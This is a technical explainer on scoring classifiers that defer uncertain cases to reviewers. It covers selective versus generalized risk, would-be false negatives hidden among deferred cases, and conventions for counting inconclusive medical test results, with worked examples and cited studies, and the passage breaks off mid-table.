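# Evaluating classifiers that defer uncertain cases: error among accepted cases and false negatives among deferred ones

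## How a referral threshold works and what it counts

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into those that have some condition, such as a cancer on a scan or a threat in a message, and those that don't. Many classifiers decide only the cases where their output is clear and pass the rest to a person, a further test or a slower model. Researchers call this a reject option, selective classification or selective prediction, and in medicine they often call it referral.

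A case is positive if it truly has the condition and negative if it does not, regardless of the classifier's output. An accepted case is one for which the classifier's answer is final. A deferred case is one that the classifier leaves undecided and passes to a reviewer, which may be a person or a system. Deferred cases are difficult to score because an error rate compares answers with the truth, and the classifier gives no answer for these cases.

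### Why systems defer, and where the idea began

The idea comes from machines that read print. In 1957 C. K. Chow, working at the Burroughs Corporation, described a character reader that could either name a character or decline to name any. VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues*, a section of a computer-vision bibliography, lists that paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Ashok Agrawala reprinted it, with Chow's 1970 sequel, in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's main concern was the undetected error, such as a four that the machine reads as a nine. A rejected character is at least rescanned or inspected by hand. But any rejection rule also rejects some characters that the machine would have read correctly, so Chow's 1970 paper describes the exchange of errors for rejections as "seldom one for one". As the error rate falls, avoiding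 each further error takes more rejections. Both papers look for the best available exchange, and both base the rule on the relative weights given to an error, a rejection and a correct reading.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked what a system can guarantee when it has to learn from a finite sample, and framed the problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. They split the system into a classifier, which supplies answers, and a selection function, which accepts or rejects each case. Coverage is the probability that a case is accepted. Risk is the average loss on accepted cases, which equals the classifier's error rate on those cases if each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0. Chow had measured errors as a share of all cases, including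 rejected ones, but later work on selective classification mostly follows El-Yaniv and Wiener in counting only accepted cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) still defines a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a selection function, which applies a threshold to a confidence score, and credits both Chow and El-Yaniv and Wiener.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write that deferral improves performance on the cases the model keeps and saves human time when people need to look at only a few. In medicine, regulation is another reason to defer. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared only a handful of machine-learning devices for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and expected clinicians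 to oversee every use of the others. Deferral falls between these two arrangements, with the algorithm handling the easy cases and an expert handling the difficult ones. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, observe that the great majority of cervical screening slides are negative and that a specialist's time is most useful on the few that are not.

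### From a score to a deferred band

Most binary classifiers compute a score *s*, between 0 and 1, before they give an answer. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, read *s* as the model's confidence that the case is positive and 1 − *s* as its confidence that the case is negative. If the classifier has to answer, it gives the answer with the higher confidence. Albzour and Lam use that higher value as the confidence measure for their Pap smears. A score of 0.97 yields "positive" with confidence 0.97, and a score of 0.04 yields "negative" with confidence 0.96.

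The referral threshold, τ, is the lowest confidence at which the classifier's answer is accepted. With τ at 0.9, the classifier decides both of those cases. It defers a case with a score of 0.30, because its forced answer, "negative", would have a confidence of only 0.70. A low-confidence answer can still be correct. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient whose true chance of developing lung cancer is 30%. The prediction "no cancer" will most likely be correct, but a doctor would very much want to know about the 30% risk.

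A threshold of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability only if the scores are calibrated, which means that, for example, 70% of cases with a score of 0.7 are positive. Uncalibrated scores can still be useful for deferral if the classifier tends to be less confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers, but the threshold then only marks a position in the ranking of cases by confidence.

With two classes, a confidence threshold of τ is equivalent to two cut-offs on a score that runs from 0 to 1, one at 1 − τ and one at τ. The classifier calls a case negative if its score is at or below the lower cut-off, calls it positive if the score is at or above the upper one, and defers it otherwise. At τ = 0.9, it defers cases with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. At τ = 0.5, the two cut-offs are the same, so the classifier decides every case.

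Chow's 1970 paper works out such a band for a single measurement that follows two bell curves, one per class, with equal spread σ and with both classes equally common. The best rule defers every case that lies within a fixed distance of the midpoint between the two means, μ₁ and μ₂. In the present notation that distance is

σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂) × ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

If the means are two standard deviations apart, a classifier that decides every case gets 15.9% of them wrong. At τ = 0.9, the band extends 1.1 standard deviations to either side of the midpoint, past both means. Errors drop to 1.8% of all cases, but the reviewer receives 52% of cases because the threshold is high and the score is mediocre.

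The two cut-offs can be at different distances from 0.5. The lower one controls missed positives, because the classifier clears only cases that score below it, and the upper one controls false alarms. A single confidence threshold moves both cut-offs at once, which makes sense mainly when the two kinds of error matter about equally. It also treats 0.5 as the dividing line between positive and negative. For a rare and dangerous condition, a designer may want the classifier to raise the alarm at a score of 0.1. Distance from 0.5 is then the wrong measure of doubt, and two separate cut-offs describe the system better.

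Neither version catches every risky case. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where positives and negatives look alike to the model, from novelty, where a case resembles nothing in the training data. Deferring cases that score in a middle band addresses ambiguity, but a novel case, perhaps from a broken sensor, may get an extreme score and be accepted.

### The standard counts

A classifier that decides every case can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a positive case that it labels negative, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case that it labels positive. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive.

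Albzour and Lam's results show why the two errors need separate counts. They tested a single neural network and an average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells, 675 of them abnormal. With no deferral, the average made fewer mistakes in total, 25 against 31, because it raised 11 false alarms instead of 21. But it missed 14 abnormal cells where the single network missed 10, so its sensitivity was lower, 97.9% against 98.5%. That trade-off may not be worthwhile in screening because, as Albzour and Lam point out, an abnormality that passes as normal leaves the screening pathway entirely, whereas a false alarm gets a second look. About 74% of their images were also abnormal, whereas abnormal cases are the minority in a screening population, and they warn against reading their sensitivities as estimates of screening performance.

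Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier accepts, and the deferral rate is 1 minus coverage. Both are easy to measure. Chow noted in 1970 that a machine can count its rejections as it makes them, while finding its errors usually requires a human check at some stage.

### An example with 10,000 cases

In an invented set of 10,000 cases, 200 are positive, a prevalence of 2%. If the classifier has to label every case, it finds 160 of the positives and misses 40, a sensitivity of 80%. It also wrongly labels 490 of the 9,800 negatives as positive, a specificity of 95%.

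If the same classifier uses a referral threshold at which it defers 1,000 cases, its coverage is 90%. Each true class then has three possible outcomes instead of two.

| True class | Called positive | Called negative | Deferred | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 114 | 6 | 80 | 200 |
| Negative | 178 | 8,702 | 920 | 9,800 |
| All cases | 292 | 8,708 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The 6 cases in the top row are accepted false negatives, meaning positives that the classifier called negative with enough confidence for the answer to stand. Nobody will routinely review them. The 80 beside them are deferred positives, and the table does not show what happens to them after deferral.

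It also does not show how the classifier would have labeled the 1,000 deferred cases. To find that out, an evaluator has to go back to the classifier's forced answers on those cases.

| True class | Would have called positive | Would have called negative | Total deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| Negative | 312 | 608 | 920 |

Deferral has withheld 346 wrong answers (34 misses and 312 false alarms). It has also withheld 654 right ones, nearly two for every mistake, which is the problem Chow complained about. That rate is not necessarily bad. The classifier gives about 48 right answers for every wrong one on the accepted cases, so mistakes are much more common among the deferred cases.

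### Two ways for a false negative to disappear

Without deferral, the classifier misses 40 positives. With deferral, the table shows 6 false negatives because the other 34 are now in the deferred column. The classifier is no better than before and would still miss the same 40 if it had to classify every case. The 34 are would-be false negatives, meaning deferred positives that the classifier would have called negative if it had not deferred them.

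Common scoring methods leave deferred cases out of the count. *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification using Wilson Score Kernel Density (2026)*, for instance, plots recall against coverage and counts true positives and false negatives after removing the least confident cases. In the example, this method raises sensitivity from 160 out of 200, or 80%, to 114 out of 120, or 95%. The higher figure is correct for the positives the classifier accepts, but it is easy to mistake for the share of all positives the classifier finds, which is 114 out of 200, or 57%.

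Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that predictions on rejected cases can be arbitrary, because they do not count towards the risk on accepted cases. For example, two classifiers that agree on all 9,000 accepted cases have the same accepted-case error rate, even if one would miss every deferred positive and the other would find every one.

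The system's design partly determines whether an evaluator can identify the deferred cases that the classifier would have wrongly labeled negative. With a dependent rejector, as Hendrickx and colleagues call it, the classifier produces an answer first and the rejector then estimates how reliable that answer is, so the system can log the withheld answer. A separated rejector filters out cases before they reach the classifier, so an evaluator would have to run the classifier on the rejected cases separately.

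A false negative can also go uncounted after the classifier defers a case. A reviewer miss is a deferred positive that the reviewer calls negative. The outcome for the patient, or for the target of the threat, is the same as if the classifier had cleared the case. The miss is not among the classifier's errors, because the classifier never decided the case. It also doesn't show up when the reviewer is tested on ordinary cases, because those are not the cases the classifier found hard. The miss is counted only if somebody follows deferred cases through to a confirmed diagnosis or its equivalent.

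Would-be false negatives and reviewer misses overlap only in part, so adding them together would be a mistake. Suppose the reviewer in the example misses 8 of the 80 deferred positives, 5 of them from the 34 that the classifier would have missed and 3 from the 46 that it would have found. The reviewer then catches 29 positives that the classifier alone would have missed, but misses 3 that it would have caught. Together, the classifier and reviewer miss 14 positives. The classifier alone would miss 40, and the accepted-case count includes only 6.

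## Error rates among accepted cases and their denominators

The classifier in the example accepts 9,000 cases and makes 184 errors on them: 6 missed positives and 178 false alarms. An evaluator can divide those errors by the accepted cases or by all cases, and can count missed positives separately. Each choice gives a different percentage for the same results.

### Selective risk and generalized risk

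Selective risk is the number of errors among accepted cases divided by the number of accepted cases. Generalized risk is the same number of errors divided by the number of all cases, including deferred ones.

Selective risk = 184 / 9,000 = 2.04%

Generalized risk = 184 / 10,000 = 1.84%

If the classifier had to answer every case, it would make 530 errors, and both rates would be 5.3%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain selective risk and generalized risk as two different probabilities. Selective risk estimates the chance that an accepted case is misclassified. A patient whose scan the classifier has just cleared would want this figure. Generalized risk estimates the chance that an incoming case will be both accepted and misclassified. A hospital deciding whether to run all its scans through the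 system would want this one, because it doesn't yet know which scans the classifier will defer. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calls generalized risk "accepted-error mass".

A simple equation connects the two:

generalized risk = coverage × selective risk.

Generalized risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, the share of cases accepted, so any two of these figures give the third. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, tested a classifier on 811 patients with breast lesions, each with two ultrasound images. The classifier accepted 731 patients and made 67 errors on them, so its selective risk was 9.2% (67/731) and its generalized risk was 8.3% (67/811). With no deferral, it made about 94 errors, or 11.6% of all 811 patients.

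A weakness of generalized risk is that it falls as a system defers more cases, even at random, and reaches zero when the system defers them all. Nazarov and colleagues calculated that accepting 731 patients at random would have left 84.7 errors among them on average. Random deferral would have cut generalized risk from 11.6% to 10.4% without changing selective risk.

A skin-lesion study shows how far the two rates can diverge. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, trained a classifier on clinic images and then tested it, with its acceptance rule unchanged, on smartphone photographs. On new clinic images, it accepted 32.4% of cases and got 2.14% of those wrong. On smartphone photographs, it accepted only 11.5% and got 7.03% of those wrong. An accepted answer had become more than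 three times as likely to be wrong. But multiplying the averages gives a generalized risk of 0.69% on the clinic images and 0.81% on the photographs, because the system was also accepting about a third as many cases. (The mix of diagnoses changed along with the camera, so the study can't say how much of the decline was due to the phones.)

Selective risk has the opposite weakness, since it does not show how many cases the system decided. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) points out that two very different systems can both have perfect accuracy on accepted cases. In the example, a system that deferred exactly the 530 cases the classifier gets wrong would reach 100% accuracy at 94.7% coverage. A system that deferred those 530 and another 5,000 that the classifier gets right would also reach 100%, but at 44.7% coverage and with about ten times as many cases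 sent to the reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calls selective accuracy "not meaningful" unless coverage appears alongside it. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) adds that even with both figures, systems that reject different fractions cannot be compared directly. If one system has a lower selective risk and the other a higher coverage, choosing between them requires deciding how bad a deferral is relative to an error.

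### Three rates for the same six misses

Both rates count missed positives and false alarms together. When positives are rare, most of the total is false alarms. If the classifier in the example missed all 120 of the positives it accepts instead of 6, its selective risk would be 298 / 9,000, or 3.3%, still below its 5.3% error rate with no deferral.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) therefore computes the error rate separately for the accepted cases in each true class. In the example, the rate is 5% for positives (6 of 120) and 2% for negatives (178 of 8,880). The pooled rate, 2.04%, is almost the same as the rate for negatives because nearly all accepted cases are negative.

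But 5% is only one of three percentages that an evaluator could report for the 6 misses.

| Missed positives as a share of | With deferral | No deferral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted positives | 6 / 120 = 5% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| All positives | 6 / 200 = 3% | 40 / 200 = 20% |
| Accepted "negative" answers | 6 / 8,708 = 0.07% | 40 / 9,350 = 0.43% |

All three rates are correct. The classifier misses 5% of the positives it accepts. It gives a wrong "negative" to 3% of all positives, accepted or deferred. Among the cases it calls negative, 0.07% are in fact positive, which is the rate a person with a negative result wants to know.

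Of the three rates, the 0.07% is the least useful for comparing systems tested on different populations, because it depends heavily on prevalence. At 2% prevalence, a program that called every case negative would be wrong only 2% of the time. If prevalence rose to 20% and the classifier treated positives and negatives as before, the share of its negative answers that were wrong would rise from 0.07% to 0.84%. The other two rates would not change, because they count only positives. Rava and Gang also warn that reliable answers for each label do not guarantee a low error rate within each true class. In the example, 99.93% of negative answers are correct, but the classifier misses 5% of the positives it accepts.

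The 5% miss rate does not change with prevalence, but it depends on which positives the system accepts. Suppose a second classifier defers 180 of the 200 positives and misses 1 of the other 20. Its miss rate among accepted positives is also 5%, though it has decided only 20 of the 200. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that deferring every minority-class case achieves high accuracy but poor safety. When positives are the minority class, this policy accepts none of them, so the miss rate has a denominator of zero and would not reveal the problem. Rava and Gang count 0/0 as 0, so under their convention the policy would even have a perfect score on positives.

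The 3% is a share of all 200 positives in the test set, so systems tested on the same cases can be compared directly on how many positives they wrongly clear. The second classifier clears 1, or 0.5%, against 3% for the first, but only because it defers more. It is no more accurate on the positives it decides. Rava and Gang object to dividing by the whole class for this reason: a rule may make few errors because it rarely makes a decision. A fair comparison needs to include the deferred positives as well as the misses. The first classifier finds 57% of positives, misses 3% and defers 40%, while the second finds 9.5%, misses 0.5% and defers 90%.

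Studies use both accepted cases and all cases as denominators for error rates. When Nazarov and colleagues fixed the deferral threshold on a separate group of patients, the classifier accepted 221 of the 265 cancers and called 46 of them benign. They report this as 20.8% of accepted cancers and as 17.4% of all cancers. The 17.4% is not comparable with another study's error rate among accepted cancers, because its denominator includes the 44 deferred cancers.

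*Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026) evaluates software that sorts images from wildlife cameras. It reports the number of animals wrongly dismissed as background as a percentage of all true animals. On one collection, the software dismissed 2.3% of animals when it could defer and 7.3% when the researchers made it decide the cases it had deferred. On another, the rate rose from 4.1% to 9.2%. Since the denominator stayed the same, the whole increase comes from animals that the software had deferred. Most other percentages in the evaluation, including the share of cases deferred, use all detections as the denominator, so they cannot be added to these rates.

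### Recovering the error rate among deferred cases

Papers often give accuracy with no deferral, accuracy on accepted cases, and coverage, but not accuracy on the deferred cases. A reader can calculate it. Let *r* be the error rate with no deferral, *c* the coverage, *s* the selective risk, and *d* the error rate the classifier would have had on the deferred cases. Every error in *r* is on a case that the system either accepts or defers, so

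*r* = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *d*.

Rearranging gives

*d* = (*r* − *c* × *s*) / (1 − *c*).

In the example, *d* is (5.3% − 1.84%) / 0.1 = 34.6%, which matches the 346 withheld errors among 1,000 deferred cases.

Jafaridarabjerdi and Lin (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, trained a model to decide which skin lesions need a biopsy. Their data set had 10,010 records, 1,954 of them positive. The model was 92.4% accurate overall. When it deferred the 10% of cases it was least certain about, accuracy on the rest was 95.1%, and when it deferred 20%, accuracy was 98.2%. The error rates among the deferred cases follow:

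- 10% deferred: (7.6% − 0.9 × 4.9%) / 0.1 = 32%
- 20% deferred: (7.6% − 0.8 × 1.8%) / 0.2 = 31%

As in the running example, accuracy rises only because the calculation leaves out hard cases. Here, the model would have been right on about 69% of them. The least certain fifth of cases holds about four-fifths of the errors, so the uncertainty score separates risky cases from safe ones well. Within that fifth, the score barely separates cases by risk, since the model would get about 32% of the first tenth wrong and about 30% of the second.

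We cannot tell from these figures how many lesions the system wrongly clears. With no deferral, the model made 149 false negatives and 612 false positives. After it defers 20% of cases, about 144 errors remain among those it accepts. The paper does not report how many of these are false negatives, so anywhere from none to all of them could be missed biopsies. Jafaridarabjerdi and Lin report that the model was much less certain when it was wrong, including on false negatives, so it probably deferred many of the misses.

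The same equation works within one class if a paper reports coverage for that class. In the running example, the classifier accepts 60% of positives and misses 5% of those. With no deferral, it misses 20% of all positives. It would therefore have missed (20% − 0.6 × 5%) / 0.4 = 42.5% of the deferred positives, or 34 of 80.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the counts needed to check the method. The model sorted 5,000 clinical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories with 71.5% accuracy. With deferral, it accepted 72.3% of the notes and was 84.4% accurate on them. The equation gives an error rate of 62% for the deferred notes. By the published counts, the model made about 1,425 errors, about 564 on accepted notes and 861 on the 1,385 deferred notes, which also gives a 62% error rate for the deferred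 notes.

The calculation needs overall and accepted-case figures for the same answers on the same cases. Shakir and colleagues, however, report overall accuracy before adjusting the model's probabilities but apply their acceptance rule after the adjustment. They adjust each diagnosis separately, which can change which diagnosis ranks first, so the calculation would give only an approximation for their system. Rounding also matters when a system defers few cases. If a paper rounds both accuracies to a tenth of a percentage point, the result can be off by about 1 point at 10% deferral and by about 10 points at 1% deferral.

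The error rate among deferred cases is how often the classifier would have been wrong if forced to answer. It does not measure harm, because nobody acted on those answers. A high rate also does not mean that deferral solved the problem. Ali and colleagues attribute the 60% drop in accepted errors to deferral "rather than diagnostic correction". They suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would correct 70% of the 861 withheld errors, or 603, which would leave 258 uncorrected. Reviewers could also make mistakes on the 524 deferred notes that the model would have classified correctly.

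### A comparison on passport photographs

*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, November 2026) shows how much the choice of denominator can matter when comparing deferral methods. The study used BioGaze, an open-source program that checks passport photographs against international rules and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of 14 requirements, such as open eyes, a uniform background and no sunglasses. A positive here is a violation. For each requirement, the researchers trained a logistic regression to score the likelihood of a violation from BioGaze's 14 verdicts and seven other outputs, such as head angle.

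The researchers then compared seven strategies. Two of them, BioGaze alone and the logistic classifier alone, always decide. The other five can defer by asking for the photograph to be retaken. Chow's rule uses a single confidence threshold. The two-cut-off rule uses cut-offs chosen to minimize a loss in which a missed violation counts ten times as much as a false alarm. The researchers tuned both rules to defer about 10% of decisions. The remaining three strategies use conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from labeled examples to limit how often the system rules out the true label.

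The photographs were synthetic images of 275 invented people. The researchers put 60% of the people in a training set, 20% in a set for choosing thresholds and 20% in a test set, so that no face appeared in two sets. They repeated this with five different splits. The table gives average percentages, with each requirement on each photograph counted as a separate decision. The share of violations sent for a retake is calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

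| Strategy | Violations found, of those decided | Violations found, of all | Violations sent for retake | Violations passed as compliant | False alarms, of all compliant cases | All decisions sent for retake | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BioGaze alone | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Logistic classifier alone | 93.7 | 93.7 | 0 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Chow's rule | 95.3 | 80.0 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
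| Two cut-offs | 94.3 | 79.8 | 15.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Conformal, one threshold for both classes | 94.2 | 80.8 | 14.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Conformal, one threshold per class | 95.8 | 87.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| Conformal, randomized adaptive sets | 95.9 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The five deferring strategies differ little among decided cases, where they find 94% to 96% of violations. They find 80% to 89% of all violations, including deferred ones. Chow's rule and the randomized conformal method wrongly pass nearly the same share of violations, but Chow's rule sends more than twice as many violations for a retake.

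Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova also ran Chow's rule at three deferral rates, sending 4.9%, 9.6% and 14.3% of decisions for a retake. As deferral increased, the share of violations detected among non-deferred cases rose slightly, from 94.8% to 95.3% and 95.9%, but the share detected among all cases fell from 87.6% to 80.0% and 73.6%. A reader who saw only the figures for non-deferred cases would conclude that more deferral made the system slightly better at finding violations.

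The logistic classifier would have caught most of the violations that Chow's rule deferred. On its own, the classifier passes 6.3% of violations as compliant. Chow's rule withholds some of the classifier's answers but never changes one, and it passes 3.9%. The deferred cases therefore include the remaining 2.4% of all violations, which the classifier would have missed. The rule sent 16.1% of all violations for a retake, so the classifier would have been right on about 85% of those deferred.

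Selective risk gives another ranking. The two-cut-off rule has the lowest, at 1.8%, but it passes 4.8% of violations as compliant, a higher share than three of the other four deferring strategies. This difference is about as large as the variation between splits, so it may be due to chance. Only one decision in 14 concerns a violation, so a rule that avoids false alarms can have a low selective risk without being especially good at catching violations.

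The absolute figures are probably too favorable. Real photographs can violate several requirements or none, but every image used for these rates violates exactly one, so a classifier can learn that a violation of one requirement means the other 13 are met. When the researchers withheld BioGaze's verdicts on the other requirements, the logistic classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.8% to 10.7%.

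The researchers also tested whether a plain classifier that never defers could do as well. They recalibrated the logistic scores and moved the cut-off between "compliant" and "violation" through its whole range, recording the violations found and the false alarms at each setting. They conclude that this classifier "matches or weakly dominates the conformal methods", meaning that it found at least as many violations for a given rate of false alarms. Part of the gap arises because the comparison counts every retake as a missed violation, even though a retake keeps the bad photograph from being accepted. Counting retakes as catches would raise the share of violations stopped by the randomized conformal method from 89.0% to 96.2%.

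## Scoring deferred cases as right, wrong or inconclusive

Medical researchers had to score undecided cases long before classifiers could defer them. A heart scan may be too blurred to read, a biopsy needle may collect no cells, and a blood marker may fall between the values typical of healthy people and those typical of sick people. These results don't fit the standard table, which counts only true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

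In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) complained that investigators either dropped patients with such results or put them in the wrong cell. They proposed a six-cell table that splits positive results, negative results and those that are neither by whether the patient truly has the disease. The first table of the running example has the same six cells, with "deferred" as the third result.

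Simel and colleagues also wanted researchers to report a "test yield". Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, define it as the percentage of results used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. If a study leaves out its inconclusive results, yield equals coverage, which is 90% in the example.

### Intermediate, indeterminate and uninterpretable results

Simel and colleagues call a result uninterpretable if the test fell below a minimum standard, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample. An intermediate result comes from an adequate test and is stronger evidence of disease than a negative result but weaker than a positive one. An indeterminate result does not change the probability of disease. Shinkins and colleagues found that published studies often use the three terms interchangeably.

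Likelihood ratios distinguish intermediate results from indeterminate ones. A result's likelihood ratio is the share of positives that get it divided by the share of negatives that get it, so a ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. The classifier in the example defers 40% of positives and 9.4% of negatives, which gives deferral a ratio of 4.3, compared with about 31 for a "positive" answer and 0.03 for a "negative" one. Deferral is therefore an intermediate result here, and it is fairly strong evidence that a case is positive, raising the chance from 2% to 8%.

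An inconclusive result can also make disease less likely. Shinkins and colleagues examine a study in which Blick and colleagues evaluated CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer.

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

About 20% of these patients had cancer, but only 9% of those with an inconclusive scan did. That is still well above the 1.6% among patients with a negative scan, so sending the inconclusive group home would be a mistake.

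Shinkins and colleagues also distinguish between valid and invalid inconclusive results. A result is invalid if it is missing or uninterpretable, and valid if the test worked properly but gave no clear answer. Repeating the test can often fix an invalid result, but a valid one should stay much the same. For example, if a classifier defers a sharp image because it scored 0.30, the result is valid and running the program again will not help. If it defers an image because the lens was dirty, the result is invalid and a new photograph may settle it. Simel and colleagues put both kinds in the six-cell table. Shinkins and colleagues would include only valid results there and list the invalid ones separately with their causes, which seems more useful for reducing deferrals.

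But invalid results are not always random. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which the weight of a patient's aortic valve, which increases with calcium deposits, was related to whether doctors could read the image.

### One classifier, five pairs of figures

The six counts describe the outcome fully, but most readers want one sensitivity and one specificity. To calculate these, an evaluator has to decide how to count deferred cases. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guidance page for diagnostic study authors, mentions a "worst-case scenario", in which all deferred cases count as errors, and a "best-case scenario", in which they all count as correct. The table applies these and three other conventions to the example.

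| Deferred cases count as | Sensitivity | Specificity | Equivalent to |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Excluded | 114 / 120 = 95% | 8,702 / 8,880 = 98.0% | Ignoring the deferred cases |
| Errors | 114 / 200 = 57% | 8,702 / 9,800 = 88.8% | A reviewer who is always wrong |
| Positive | 194 / 200 = 97% | 8,702 / 9,800 = 88.8% | Following up every deferred case |
| Negative | 114 / 200 = 57% | 9,622 / 9,800 = 98.2% | Following up none of them |
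| Correct | 194 / 200 = 97% | 9,622 / 9,800 = 98.2% | A reviewer who is always right |

The classifier gave the same answers in every row, yet its sensitivity ranges from 57% to 97%.

Excluding deferred cases is suitable for describing how far a user can trust the answers the classifier does give. Shinkins and colleagues see few other justifications for leaving out valid inconclusive results. In the urography study, exclusion would have produced a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, making the scan look nearly perfect. Shinkins and colleagues object less to excluding technical failures. Blick and colleagues dropped five failed scans after finding that the failures were unrelated to whether the patient had cancer, and still reported what went wrong.

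Counting deferred cases as positive suits a system in which a deferral leads to the same follow-up as an alarm. Blick and colleagues considered using the scan instead of a flexible camera for the first examination of the bladder. Missing a cancer is so serious that patients with inconclusive scans would go on to the more invasive rigid camera, as would those with positive scans. The scan has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83% when scored this way. The share of patients counted as positive who have cancer falls from 99% to 58%. In the running example, the same share falls from 39% to 15%, because 1,292 people need follow-up instead of 292.

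Under this convention, deferring cases can raise a test's sensitivity, so reports need to give specificity too. *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography* (2022) reports an extreme case. The study covered 100 patients awaiting heart valve replacement, and 84 of them had at least one stretch of heart artery that the scan could not show clearly. The researchers rated those stretches as possible disease. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 11.4%, which works out to 8 patients whom the scan could clear.

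*Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) gives results for similar patients with and without the unreadable arteries, which made up 78 of the 285 arteries. Including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66%, and the share of positive findings that were correct from 56% to 27%. The share of negative findings that were correct stayed at 95%. These figures are consistent with counting every unreadable artery as positive, and they imply that only about one in ten of them was diseased.

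Counting deferred cases as negative is right when a deferral leads to no action. A message filter might leave uncertain messages in place until a moderator reviews them, and moderators might never get through the queue. The 80 deferred positives are then misses in practice. Despite these misses, specificity is slightly higher than with exclusion, at 98.2%, because the 920 deferred negatives now count as correctly cleared.

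Some researchers avoid choosing by reporting one extra figure. Shinkins and colleagues describe "effectiveness", the number of correct answers divided by the number of all cases. In the example it is 8,816 / 10,000, or 88.2%, which equals coverage minus generalized risk. With no deferral, the same classifier is correct on 94.7% of cases. Deferring more cases can never raise effectiveness, because it can only remove correct answers from the count. Effectiveness is a reasonable measure of how much work the classifier finishes by itself, but it does not count mistakes avoided by deferring. Shinkins and colleagues also doubt that unfamiliar figures will get readers' attention when reported beside a sensitivity and a specificity.

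They recommend analyzing a test as it is used in practice, and publishing a second analysis that includes any valid inconclusive results the first one left out. The choice of analysis can greatly change the measured accuracy. They cite a study of knee scans that graded possible cartilage tears on a five-point scale, in which specificity ranged from 94% to 47% depending on which grades counted as positive.

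### Intention to diagnose

The harshest convention counts a result that can't be evaluated as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't. Researchers call this "intention to diagnose", by analogy with drug trials that analyze every patient assigned to a treatment, including those who never took it.

Some later papers swap the two labels. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, describes unevaluable patients with the disease as false positives and those without it as false negatives. This cannot be right, because a false positive is by definition a person without the disease. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, make the same mistake in one passage but state the rule correctly in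 another.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey applied the rule in 2012 to coronary CT angiography, a scan of the arteries that supply the heart. They found 120 studies, with 10,287 patients, in which every patient also had conventional angiography, where a doctor threads a tube into the arteries. The conventional angiography result served as the true diagnosis. According to Landsheer, 109 of the studies had results that nobody could evaluate. Only 26, with 2,298 patients, published enough detail to fill in all six cells. The work also formed Schütz's doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013).

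Across those 26 studies, sensitivity was 98.2% when unevaluable results were left out and 92.7% when they were counted as errors. The share of diseased patients whom the scan failed to identify roughly quadrupled, from 1.8% to 7.3%. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4, and that of a negative scan rose from 0.02 to 0.09. Schuetz and colleagues concluded that the lower accuracy figures are more realistic.

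Ma and colleagues later analyzed the same 26 studies with a different statistical model and four of the conventions.

| Unevaluable scans count as | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |
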